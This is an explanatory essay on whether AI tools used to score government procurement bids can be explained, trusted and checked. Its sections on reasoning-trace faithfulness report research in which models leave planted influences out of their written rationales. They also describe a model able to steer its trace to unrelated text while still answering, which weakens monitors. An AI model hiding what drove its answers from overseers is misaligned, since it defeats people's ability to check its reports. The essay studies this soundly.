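Researchers have proved that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only the attributions may do no better than random guessing at how the model responds to a feature, for instance whether increasing it raises or lowers the output. Many pairs of models produce identical attributions but respond completely differently to the same change in a feature.

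The invented score shows a simple version of this problem. Delivering on time would cut B's score from 80 to 30, but lateness receives zero points when B is measured against the incumbent, which might suggest that B has nothing to gain from being punctual.

The proof concerns the worst case, and it does not apply to very simple models, such as those that just add up weighted inputs. But the researchers also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem isn't limited to contrived models. Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model repeatedly. To find out whether lateness affects B's score, for example, the agency can change only B's delivery record and look at the new score.

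*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint from May, adds a difficulty that arises when inputs overlap. Suppose late deliveries and customer complaints nearly always rise together. Two models could then be equally accurate even if one predicts failures mainly from lateness and the other mainly from complaints. The preprint shows that, in such cases, no ranking of features can be faithful to the model in use, stay the same across equally good models, and put every feature in order all at once. The researchers verified the core proof with proof-checking software.

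If a vendor retrains its model between the award and a protest hearing, the main reason for B's score could change from lateness to complaints while the score barely moves. B's lawyers would say that the agency had invented a reason after the fact. Keeping the version of the model that produced the original score would help, though it would not show that lateness was the real problem.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attributions, which credit each input separately, can fail even on very simple functions if a single group of inputs is correlated. It proposes crediting whole groups instead. B would learn that "delivery problems", meaning lateness and complaints together, accounted for most of its score. This is less precise than a ranked list, but it is probably enough for a debriefing.

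### What would have changed the score

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) as a way to inform people about automated decisions without describing the whole model. For supplier B, the explanation would be that its score would have been 30 instead of 80 if its deliveries had been on time.

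This is often more useful to a bidder than a breakdown of points. Suppose the agency treats any score above 40 as high risk. Punctual deliveries would take B out of the high-risk group, but becoming an established firm would not, because an established firm with late deliveries scores 50. B now knows to improve its punctuality before the next competition and to check its delivery record. If the late deliveries belonged to another company with a similar name, B can show that the mistake put it in the high-risk group.

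A counterfactual explanation can be accurate even when the score it explains is worthless. If a tool added 50 points to the score of every company whose name began with B, the vendor could truthfully explain that a name beginning with another letter would have lowered the score. That explanation would also expose the flaw. If the tool instead penalized a plausible feature like lateness too heavily, the error would be much harder to notice. To find it, someone would have to compare past scores with how the suppliers later performed and count the false alarms.

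A score usually has more than one counterfactual, too. In a model with forty inputs, better finances, fewer subcontractors or a different headquarters might each lower B's score. An agency that reports only one of these may hide a reason that B could have challenged. A bidder cannot make some changes, and others produce a company unlike any in the training data, such as one with perfect deliveries and hundreds of complaints about late deliveries. The model will still score such a company, but there is little reason to trust the result.

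### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this effort is misdirected. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that important decisions should rest on models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules or small scoring tables.

Her main argument is against explanations that imitate a complex model with a simpler one. If the imitation matched the original in every case, the agency could use it instead. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the official does not know whether B is among them. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation that produced the score.

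Rudin also disputes the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. COMPAS can draw on more than 100 pieces of information about a defendant, but Rudin describes a model with three short rules, based on age, sex and number of past offenses, that predicts rearrest about as well. She expects simple models to match complex ones often when the records have meaningful categories. When many models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. *The Attribution Impossibility* also starts from the fact that many models can fit about equally well. This makes explanations of a complex model unstable, but it also makes it more likely that an agency can use a simple one instead.

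Krishna and colleagues note that deep neural networks are often more accurate than simpler models, and overlooking a failing supplier harms the agency. But supplier scores mostly use the kind of data on which Rudin's argument for readable models is strongest, such as delivery dates, defect reports and financial ratios. Since her best-known example comes from criminal justice, an agency would need to test both kinds of model on its own supplier records. If the complex model were only slightly better, I would expect the readable one to be the wiser purchase, because its scores are far easier to defend.

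Vendors also argue that companies would game a public formula. Under SPRS, for example, a supplier could dilute its penalties by collecting small contracts in many product categories. Rudin replies that a score people can game without improving is badly designed, and that publishing it helps others find the flaw. This argument works well for punctuality, since suppliers raise that score by delivering on time, but less well for fraud flags, because a dishonest company that knows exactly which pattern triggers a flag can avoid it.

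People may not check a model carefully even when they can understand it. Krishna and colleagues cite research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. An officer who understands every line of a scoring table may still miss a wrongly entered delivery date.

Free text is the hardest case for Rudin's approach. Delivery records come in tables, but a bid may run to hundreds of pages of prose, and a short list of rules can't be applied to that directly. An agency could use a language model to extract specific facts, such as the number of technicians on the night shift, along with the page on which each appears. A published formula would then turn those facts into a score. The extraction would remain opaque, but an evaluator could check each extracted fact against the bid.

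A scoring formula only works for features that the agency listed in advance. If a bidder proposed an unusual maintenance method that prevents most night-time breakdowns, the formula would not count it. Evaluators would have to read that part of the bid themselves or ask a language model to assess it and write out its reasons.

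## Does a language model's written rationale show how it reached a rating?

A supplier score is only a number, but a language model can also write out reasons for its rating. An official might receive "Marginal" for B's staffing plan, followed by a paragraph about the missing night shift. That paragraph is more text from the same model, though it reads like a record of how the model reached the rating. Researchers have found many cases in which such text leaves out something that changed the answer.

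### How the rating and the reasons get written

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose an evaluator gives a tool the solicitation, B's bid and an instruction to rate B's staffing and explain the rating. The model converts this text into numbers and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. After "Staffing rating:", it might give "Marginal" a probability of 60% and "Acceptable" 35%. The software picks one and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text, and the process continues until the report is finished.

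The order of the output matters. Let *c* be everything the tool received, *r* the rating and *e* the explanation. If the rating comes first, the probability of the whole output is

$$P(r, e \mid c) = P(r \mid c)\,P(e \mid c, r)$$

The first term does not contain *e* because the software picked "Marginal" before the model wrote any of the explanation, so the explanation cannot have caused the rating. The second term contains *r* because the explanation can depend on the rating. If the software had picked "Acceptable" instead, the model would probably have written reasons for "Acceptable", perhaps praising B's daytime team.

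An agency can tell the tool to explain first and rate second, which gives

$$P(r, e \mid c) = P(e \mid c)\,P(r \mid c, e)$$

Now the explanation can influence the rating, because the model calculates the rating from text that includes the explanation. But that text also includes everything in *c*. If the evaluator's instructions include a remark that B did badly on its last contract, the remark can lower the rating without appearing in the explanation.

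Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, write a long passage called a reasoning trace or "chain of thought" before they answer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish raw traces from their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), so an official who clicks on "reasoning" in a commercial tool may be reading a summary of the trace. The model writes the rationale in the report separately, after the trace.

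The reasons sound right because developers train models on vast amounts of human writing, in which certain kinds of sentences tend to follow a poor rating. National Law Review lists "lacks sufficient detail" and "presents performance risk", which would fit almost any bid, among the phrases that may point to AI drafting. Making the reasons faithful is much harder than making them fluent, because developers can reward a model for a correct answer but have no correct account of its internal calculations to check its explanation against. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning (training by reward) gives models an incentive to produce faithful reasoning traces.

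### Three questions about the missing night shift

For any rationale, an official can ask whether it is true of the bid, whether it supports the rating, and whether it produced the rating. The answers can differ. An evaluator can check whether B's plan lacks a night shift by reading the plan, and whether that gap supports "Marginal" by comparing it with the solicitation. If the agency had asked only for technicians on call at night, B could have nobody on site overnight and still deserve "Acceptable". The evaluator cannot tell from either document whether the gap produced the rating, because that is a fact about the tool.

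Suppose the evaluator typed that B "let us down" on an earlier contract. The tool rates B's staffing "Marginal" when the remark is included and consistently rates it "Acceptable" when it is not. The rationale for "Marginal" is unfaithful because it mentions only the night shift and leaves out the remark that changed the rating. The official can still record the weakness, since B's plan schedules nobody overnight and the solicitation requires somebody. But the official should not assume that the gap alone justifies "Marginal", because the tool gave the same gap a milder rating without the remark.

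A faithful rationale can also be wrong about the proposal. Suppose B's staffing table continues onto a second page, which lists a shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and the tool misses that page. Its trace says that nobody works overnight and that B's staffing is therefore "Marginal". If someone corrected that one line in the trace, the rating would rise to "Acceptable". The rationale therefore correctly identifies what drove the rating, even though B's proposal does include an overnight shift.

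The unfaithful rationale would be a better starting point for the award decision than the faithful one. An unfaithful rationale is most dangerous in its evaluative part, because an influence it never mentions may have led the model to choose a word as strong as "significant".

### Planting a cue and looking for it in the reasons

Researchers usually test the faithfulness of written reasoning by adding a hint that changes the model's answer. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record its choice. Then they ask again with a hint, such as a note that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the hint.

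Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). They used cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or a pattern in where the correct answers appeared in the examples. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with six kinds of hint and two models built to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an official should not take length as a sign that a rationale is complete.

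Both models are old, and newer results vary widely. Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. The rate at which they mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The average was only 53.9% for hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user, which are the closest to an evaluator who accidentally reveals which bidder they prefer. Small differences between models mean little, because Young found elsewhere that the overall rate can move by 12.9 percentage points depending on what researchers count as a mention.

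These rates can make the text that officials receive look more complete than it is. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, another 2026 study of 12 open-weight models, compared traces with visible answers in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the result. The models mentioned the hint only in the trace in 55.4% of cases and nowhere in another 11.8%, so the visible answer left it out about two-thirds of the time. That figure is more relevant than the trace rates to an agency that receives only the finished rationale.

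Whether the trace mentions a cue also depends on where the cue comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared cues in the user's message with cues in text that a software tool returned to the model. In 12 of 15 models, the trace mentioned a subtle cue from the user more often than an explicit one from the tool. Many bid-evaluation systems would probably use such a tool to fetch passages from proposals. If the pattern carries over, a bidder's sales language could affect a rating and leave less evidence in the trace than an evaluator's remark would.

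Writing style may also influence a rating. In *David Timm and Pamela Isom*, an interview on the podcast AI or Not, Timm cites research on hiring data in which language models preferred text they had written themselves. A tool built on ChatGPT might favor a bid that its author drafted with ChatGPT, and the rationale would more likely cite a "clear management approach" than a familiar writing style. Nobody has shown that this happens in bid evaluation, but an agency could check for it by rewording a bid without changing its content and comparing the ratings.

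An unmentioned influence can be harmless. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model's reasoning mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Suppose an evaluator tells a tool to look for a gap in B's rota, and the rota does lack a night shift. The rationale might correctly report the gap without mentioning the tip, which would make it an unfaithful account of how the tool found the gap.

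In all these tests, the researchers planted the cue, so they knew what to look for. A real bid runs to hundreds of pages, and nobody has a list of everything in it that might affect a rating. A rationale could mention one influence and omit five others, so even the best rate, 89.9%, does not measure how likely a rationale is to be complete.

### Do the written steps do any work?

Another way to test a trace is to remove one of its steps and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested four models this way. Three depended on their steps most consistently when the evidence conflicted, as in a film review that praises the story and criticizes the acting. Even then, removing a step changed the answer only 28% to 35% of the time. The fourth, MiniMax-M2.5, depended on its steps at least 66% of the time on every task. Bids nearly always mix good and bad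 features, so written steps may matter more in bid evaluation than in simpler work. An official still can't tell which sentences in a particular rationale affected the result.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks people should stop reading traces, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer, as thought. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025) argue that calling this text "reasoning" or "thinking" is misleading because it suggests the steps a person would take. Quanta Magazine reports that Kambhampati's laboratory also found that a model could do just as well on a formal reasoning task with incorrect or irrelevant traces. On this view, the extra text can help a model reach an answer without describing how it got there.

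Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite position. He told the magazine that the point of the company's reasoning models is that they reason "like a human would", and he dismissed some earlier criticism as the result of a quirk in obsolete models. Newer models do solve much harder problems, but a correct answer doesn't show that the accompanying text fully explains how the model reached it, and OpenAI's own tests of its newest flagship model found gaps.

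An influence that a rationale leaves out is usually harder to find than a mistake in the reasons it gives. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined answers in which a model had taken an illogical shortcut without saying so. When researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own answers in a new session, it flagged a bad step in all 13 confirmed cases but also raised 40 false alarms. A check like this could help an evaluator find a gap in an argument about B's staffing, though someone would have to separate the real errors from the false alarms. It would not reveal that a remark in the instructions had lowered the rating.

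### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with a safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one type of test, OpenAI planted a hint, and a second model, used as a monitor, judged from the model's trace whether the hint had changed the answer. OpenAI then compared the monitor's judgments with what had actually happened.

At most trace lengths, Astra's traces contained less information that the monitor could use than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. They were often shorter, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer traces, but it remained in two sets of tests, including one on health questions that contained a patient's opinion. In the health tests, the planted change shifted Astra's answers overall, but the traces contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale".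 B's rating would present the same problem if the evaluator's remark had lowered it and the trace discussed only the rota. An official with one rating and one trace could not see a shift that shows up only across many answers.

On the same health questions, Astra's final answers cited the planted opinion more often than Sol's did, which OpenAI counts as a clear improvement. In the open-weight models, traces mention far more than answers do, but that pattern may not apply to every new model, so an agency would have to test the model and version it uses.

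OpenAI also measured how well each model can follow instructions about what its trace should look like. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was asked which official people called the "masked man on the white horse" and instructed to think about anything else. Its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, yet it answered correctly.

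That trace clearly did not explain the answer, but a trace that discussed horses and officials might not have either. However, OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning in unrelated text when a task requires written reasoning. The problem seems mostly confined to tasks Astra can do without written reasoning, which could plausibly include rating a short passage of a bid. These results don't measure whether Astra rates bids accurately.

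Future models may write out even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers of the model repeatedly. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reasoned without readable steps. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in Astra's architecture did not cause the increase in the model's control over its traces.

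### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They look for patterns that correspond to a concept, such as trust in a source, and may alter those patterns to see how the output changes. This can reveal influences that are missing from the written rationale.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined how language models decide which sources to trust. Its analysis of model internals found a mechanism that responds to whether a source sounds methodical, but not to whether its numbers are valid. This mechanism is active before the model starts writing its reasoning. The paper also compared four models with written reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning did not correct the problem. In both modes, a measure of how far the models favored a source differed by no more than 0.03 between valid and impossible statistics.

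If B describes a "validated workforce methodology" but gives staffing figures that do not add up, the finding suggests that a tool could credit the language and overlook the figures, so evaluators should recalculate them. But the finding describes a tendency in experiments, and can't show how much of B's rating came from the tone of the staffing section or whether the evaluator's remark mattered more. To measure that for a single bid, researchers would need access to the model's internals, which vendors of commercial models rarely give, and would have to test possible influences one at a time.

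Some researchers have tried to make a model's explanations more candid through steering. They find an internal pattern associated with mentioning influences and strengthen it while the model writes. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), hidden use of a cue still ranged from about 19% to 77% under steering, depending heavily on the cue. The researchers also warn that more mentions do not necessarily make an explanation more faithful, because steering can make a model cite a cue it did not use. For B, the tool might then cite the evaluator's remark when the rota had determined the rating.

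Even a complete internal account would settle only what produced the rating, not whether B has a night shift.

### Can a reasoning trace stand in for the official's judgment?

Timm argues in PubK's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* that a language model's written rationale cannot show how it reached a rating, because traces "do not necessarily relate to the final output". He therefore thinks traces are probably not enough to replace the documented, independent judgment that the FAR requires.

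The evidence supports his premise if "not necessarily" means "not always". Some models' traces mention most planted cues, and OpenAI found that a monitor does substantially better with the trace than with only actions and outputs. A trace that cites an improper influence is good evidence of a problem. If B's trace includes a remark that the user seems to prefer A, the official should set the rating aside. A trace that mentions no improper influence is much weaker evidence that there was none, because so many traces omit cues that changed the answer.

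His conclusion depends less on that premise than he suggests. The law already tolerates human evaluators whose stated reasons differ from what influenced them. Similarly, a rationale that misrepresents how the model reached its rating could still help connect the bids to the choice if it identifies a real gap in B's rota.

A stronger reason for Timm's conclusion is that the FAR requires the source selection authority's own judgment. Even a perfectly faithful trace would only show how a tool evaluated the bids, so better models won't remove this difficulty.

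Suppose the conclusion of a trace is that night cover is worth $3 million, and the official reads it, agrees and signs. The decision would lack the official's own reasons for paying more, even if, as an agency lawyer could argue, the official may use a trace like any other report. Two or three sentences from the official about the cost of an overnight breakdown at this site might be enough, with the trace as supporting material.

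Even when no AI is involved, an agency cannot defend a decision merely by claiming that the contracting officer exercised judgment. PubK describes a protest over a Department of Agriculture order. The contracting officer had chosen a slightly more expensive firm and written that it offered "incredible value". The agency argued that the tradeoff reflected independent judgment, and GAO rejected the argument. A model's reasoning trace full of similar praise would not have added any judgment by the contracting officer.

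George Mason University expects protesters to ask whether an agency can explain how a tool generated its outputs and whether it can reconstruct the rationale for its evaluation. A trace may partly answer the first question if the vendor discloses it and the agency saves it. The agency can answer the second without a trace if its officials recorded what they found in each bid and why it mattered.

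## How much uncertainty does a recommendation carry?

When the invented tool rated B's staffing, it gave "Marginal" a probability of 60% and "Acceptable" 35%. If the software picks ratings in those proportions, two runs on the same bid will disagree about half the time. The official sees only one rating from one run, with no sign of how close the call was. Consistent ratings would not show that the tool is right, because it could return the same wrong rating on every run.

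### Five ways an output can be wrong

| Error | What it might look like | How an official could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | B gets "Marginal" on one run and "Acceptable" on the next | Run the tool again on the same files |
| Systematic bias | Every run marks B down for its plain writing style | Reword the bid without changing its content and compare ratings |
| Invented fact | The report cites a missed deadline that appears nowhere in B's files | Look for the source |
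| Omission | The report never mentions a maintenance method that prevents most breakdowns | Read the bid itself |
| Unfamiliar contract | The vendor tested the tool on office cleaning, and the agency uses it for a research site | Compare the contract with the vendor's test cases |

An official who sees only a single output can reliably catch only some invented facts, and only by checking the output against the bid. The five kinds of error also overlap. For example, a tool might skip the second page of a staffing table on three runs out of ten, which is both an omission and random variation.

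### A near-tie

In another example, a tool scores two bids, C and D, out of 100 for management. Over very many runs, C would average 82 and D 80. Scores from single runs vary independently around those averages on a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 3, so about two-thirds of C's scores fall between 79 and 85.

How often would one comparison put D ahead? The variances of independent scores add up, so the gap between the two scores has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24. D comes out ahead whenever the gap falls below zero:

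$$P(\text{D ahead}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0 - 2}{4.24}\right) = \Phi(-0.47) \approx 0.32$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. About 32% of single comparisons would reverse the order. The two averages would have to be about 7 points apart for reversals to fall to 5%.

Running the tool several times on each bid and averaging the scores reduces the standard deviation in proportion to the square root of the number of runs. With 10 runs per bid, the averages come out in the wrong order about 7% of the time, and with 25 runs about 1%.

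Now suppose that every run also takes 5 points off C because the model dislikes C's writing style. C's long-run average drops to 77, and D wins 76% of single comparisons. After 25 runs per bid, D wins more than 99.9% of the time. Averaging has made the official more certain of the wrong order. (If the tool took 5 points off both bids, the order would survive, though a decent bid might fall below a minimum score.)

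Real tools vary from run to run. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models which of two AI-written answers was better, and repeated each of 29 comparisons 50 times. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the majority verdict. For about a quarter of the comparisons, more than 20% did. Setting the models to their least random mode reduced this variation but didn't remove it. On average, it took about 11 runs for a majority vote to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run verdict.

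These figures probably overstate the problem for most bids, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality. The models are also old. But the test resembles close competitions more than easy ones, and a protest is most likely to depend on a rating when the competition is close.

Longer documents may make scores less stable. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026), a model repeatedly scored six real British research proposals and altered versions of them. When the model read a whole proposal at once, only 14% of the variation in its scores reflected differences between the versions. Most of the rest was noise. When it reviewed one section at a time, the share rose to 50%. With a simulated panel of five reviewers with different personalities, the share was only 11%, and the panel cost far more to run.

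An agency that plans to average several runs of an AI tool should set the number of runs in advance and keep every result. Otherwise, an evaluator could keep running the tool until it favored the bidder the evaluator preferred.

### Errors that every run repeats

One of Yagubyan's two models, GPT-4o-mini, tended to pick whichever answer came first, and that answer won on 21 of the 29 questions. The other model showed no clear overall tendency toward either position. An agency can cancel much of this effect by running every comparison in both orders.

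Scoring each bid separately avoids the effect of bid order, but the order of the criteria may still matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had models score stories and article summaries on several criteria at once. In 58 of 60 statistical tests, a criterion's score depended on its place in the list. A statistically significant effect can still be small, so an agency would need to measure it on its own criteria. Yagubyan found that rephrasing the instructions without changing their meaning also changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

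A proposal's length can also affect a model's recommendation. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), which studies the scoring of clinical tests, cites earlier research showing that language models favor longer text regardless of its quality. Page limits reduce this advantage but may not eliminate it. Under a ten-page limit, a bidder who fills every page could still gain over one who answers the same question in five.

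Bidders also describe themselves favorably, and a tool may accept their descriptions too readily. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that helps Portuguese authorities assess companies' applications for money to expand abroad. In a test on 764 past applications, a language model sorted the planned activities into marketing and organizational ones. It agreed with the government's reviewers about 70% of the time, and it tended to agree more with the applicants' own labels.

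### Do models agree with expert evaluators?

There is very little published evidence on how well language models evaluate real tenders. McKinley, Dohmen and Castillo (2026) studied how much models' scores fluctuate in supplier evaluations. Supply Chain Now's headline about the study says that AI is good at picking qualified suppliers but still struggles to pick the best one. Most of the detailed evidence comes from reviewing research grant applications. Grant reviewers judge the promise of an idea more than the adequacy of a staffing plan, so the results apply only roughly to procurement.

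*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, which compared six models' rankings of 2,267 applications to two British research councils with those of the original reviewers. The paper measures agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, reached 0.26 after ten runs per application. Given two applications, its scores would pick the one that the experts preferred 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

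Agreement was low both between the model and individual reviewers and among the reviewers themselves. Pairs of reviewers had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.19 between the model and an individual reviewer. The gap was much larger for the funding panels, whose members each scored many applications. Panel members correlated with each other at 0.38 and with the model at only 0.14. The panel members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments first, which may explain part of their agreement.

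An evaluation board is probably closer to a funding panel than to scattered reviewers, since its members apply the same published criteria to every bid. If so, the panel figures are more relevant, and they suggest that a model's score is a weak substitute for a board member's. However, the model saw only two sections of each application. To protect confidential material, the research councils also required software that runs offline, which ruled out the strongest commercial models. An agency with similar rules for bids would be unable to use those models either.

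The models also gave higher scores than the reviewers did, and their scores varied less. In one funding round, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. The narrower spread keeps the bids in the same order but makes an excellent bid look only slightly better than an ordinary one. In a best-value tradeoff, that could make a justified higher price look unjustified.

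A second model may be a weak check on the first. In Sandström and Thelwall (2026), *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, several models scored 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.34 with each other but only 0.22 with the experts' scores. The models' agreement was partly based on something the experts did not reward. If two models both prefer D, the official has learned less than if two experts preferred it.

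*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) is more encouraging. It covers scientists' requests to use three instruments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Correlations between the models' rankings and those of human reviewers ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, and the models were no worse than the reviewers at identifying proposals likely to lead to publications. The publication result is valuable because it tests both models and reviewers against a later outcome, whereas most studies can only measure whether a model agrees with experts.

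Models seem to do better on narrow questions. *PRBench* (2025) had models and experts decide whether AI-written answers to professional questions met specific criteria. On a scale that discounts agreement by chance, two of the models agreed with experts at about 0.60, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.59. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) asked a model nine specific questions about freelancers' job proposals, and its scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. An agency would probably get more dependable help by asking a model whether B's plan covers each hour of the week than by asking it for a staffing score.

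An agency that tests its own tool should collect human evaluations before its reviewers start using the tool. In Portugal, the similarity between AI-written and reviewer-written summaries was 0.77 on past applications, where the two were written independently, and 0.99 in the current round, when reviewers were using the tool. The higher figure may mostly reflect reviewers keeping the tool's wording.

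### What the tool misses or makes up

Researchers can measure how often an AI tool misses problems by adding flaws to a proposal and checking whether the tool reports them. Thorne and colleagues devised 42 flaws, such as removing the justification for a cost or making the timetable unrealistically short. Across thousands of trials, the AI reviews caught 21.2% of them. The detection rate was 29% when the AI reviewed one section at a time and 17% when it read the whole proposal at once.

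The flaws most like B's missing night shift were those that weakened the project team, such as by removing key people. The reviews clearly identified these in 75 of 889 trials, or about 8%. They missed unclear writing almost entirely. The researchers suspect that models use context to fill gaps in a text and therefore don't report them. If B's plan promised that "suitable cover will be maintained", a tool might treat that as night cover, whereas a careful evaluator would ask who was on shift. The experiment used one family of models and six proposals from one university, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

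Omissions do the most damage when a tool selects which proposals people will read. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley et al., 2026) compares two ways of screening 959 proposals to an Indian government program. A selection committee had sent 323 of them to expert review. A language model would have rejected 175 of those 323, while a much simpler method, which looked for keywords chosen by people who knew the program, would have rejected 68.

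The language model's instructions were deliberately strict, and it let through 96 unsuitable proposals, compared with 115 for the keyword method. A more lenient version might have rejected fewer good proposals. But an agency that used such a filter would have trouble discovering that it was rejecting good proposals, because nobody would read the rejected ones.

Invented facts are easier to deal with. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears procurement appeals. Their answers included invented content and incorrect legal citations. Both are serious errors, but an official can find them in minutes by looking up the citation. Models can also be quite accurate when copying facts from standard documents. In Portugal's other program, which reimburses people for energy-saving home improvements, a tool compared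 claims with invoices and declarations. In a test, about 88% of its outputs were accurate, and most of the errors were minor or easy to spot.

A model that does well on one kind of document may do worse on another. The Portuguese developers considered two open models with promising results on standard tests but found that they did worse in Portuguese. In the study by Thorne and colleagues, the reviews did best, at 41%, on flaws that the researchers had planted in the funding announcements instead of the proposals. Announcements are public, so models have probably seen many of them in training, while proposals, like bids, are usually confidential.

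Roe and Turnipseed suggest asking whether a tool is working outside the data used to validate it, for example on a new type of product or an unusually structured solicitation. The official has to get the answer from the test records, because a tool that has only handled office cleaning will write just as confidently about a round-the-clock research site.

### Why most corruption flags can be wrong

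Flags for corruption or collusion are also harder to rely on because most contracts are honest. Suppose an agency awards 1,000 contracts, of which 50 are corrupt. A tool flags 80% of the corrupt contracts, or 40, but also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 honest ones, or 95. Only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30%, are correct.

In general, if a share *p* of contracts is corrupt, *s* is the share of corrupt contracts that the tool catches and *f* is the share of honest ones that it wrongly flags, then

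$$P(\text{corrupt} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

A flag from this tool raises the estimated chance that a contract is corrupt from 5% to 30%. That is enough to justify examining the contract more closely but not rejecting the bidder, since an agency that rejected a bidder after every flag would be wrong 70% of the time. If the tool's false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 1%, about 81% of its flags would be correct. If only 10 in 1,000 contracts were corrupt, just 7% of flags would be correct at the original 10% false-alarm rate.

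Tools that look for bid-rigging, in which supposed rivals agree on who will win, usually compare all the prices in a tender. When firms have arranged the result, the losing bids may cluster unnaturally just above the winning one. The economists Martin Huber and David Imhof trained machine-learning models on statistics about bid patterns in Swiss construction tenders, and other researchers have since applied the approach in more countries.

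Researchers often report such results as accuracy, the share of tenders that a model classifies correctly. An official needs to know what share of the test tenders were rigged before comparing these figures or applying them to the agency's own contracts. Suppose researchers test the invented tool on 500 rigged and 500 honest tenders. It classifies 85% of them correctly, and 89% of its flags are right. At the agency, where 5% of contracts are corrupt, only about 30% of the same tool's flags are right. Its accuracy there is about 90%, while a tool that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.

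The larger difficulty is that nobody knows all the contracts that are corrupt. Researchers can label a tender as rigged when investigators have proved it or a cartel member has confessed. They treat the other tenders as honest, although some may be rigged too.

Undiscovered cases can make a tool look less accurate than it is. Suppose investigators have uncovered only 20 of the agency's 50 corrupt contracts, and the tool flags 80% of both the known and the hidden ones, or 16 known cases and 24 hidden ones. The 24 hidden cases count as false alarms, so only 12% of the tool's flags appear to be right, when the true figure is 30%.

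Cases that investigators have missed can make a tool look much better than it is. A tool that learned from proven cases may recognize only the methods that investigators already know. It might catch 18 of the 20 known cases but only 3 of the 30 hidden ones. The agency would measure a catch rate of 90%, but the real rate would be 42%. Thorough audits of a random sample of contracts, including ones the tool didn't flag, would give a better estimate, though they would still miss any scheme that the auditors couldn't recognize.

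### What a confidence figure is worth

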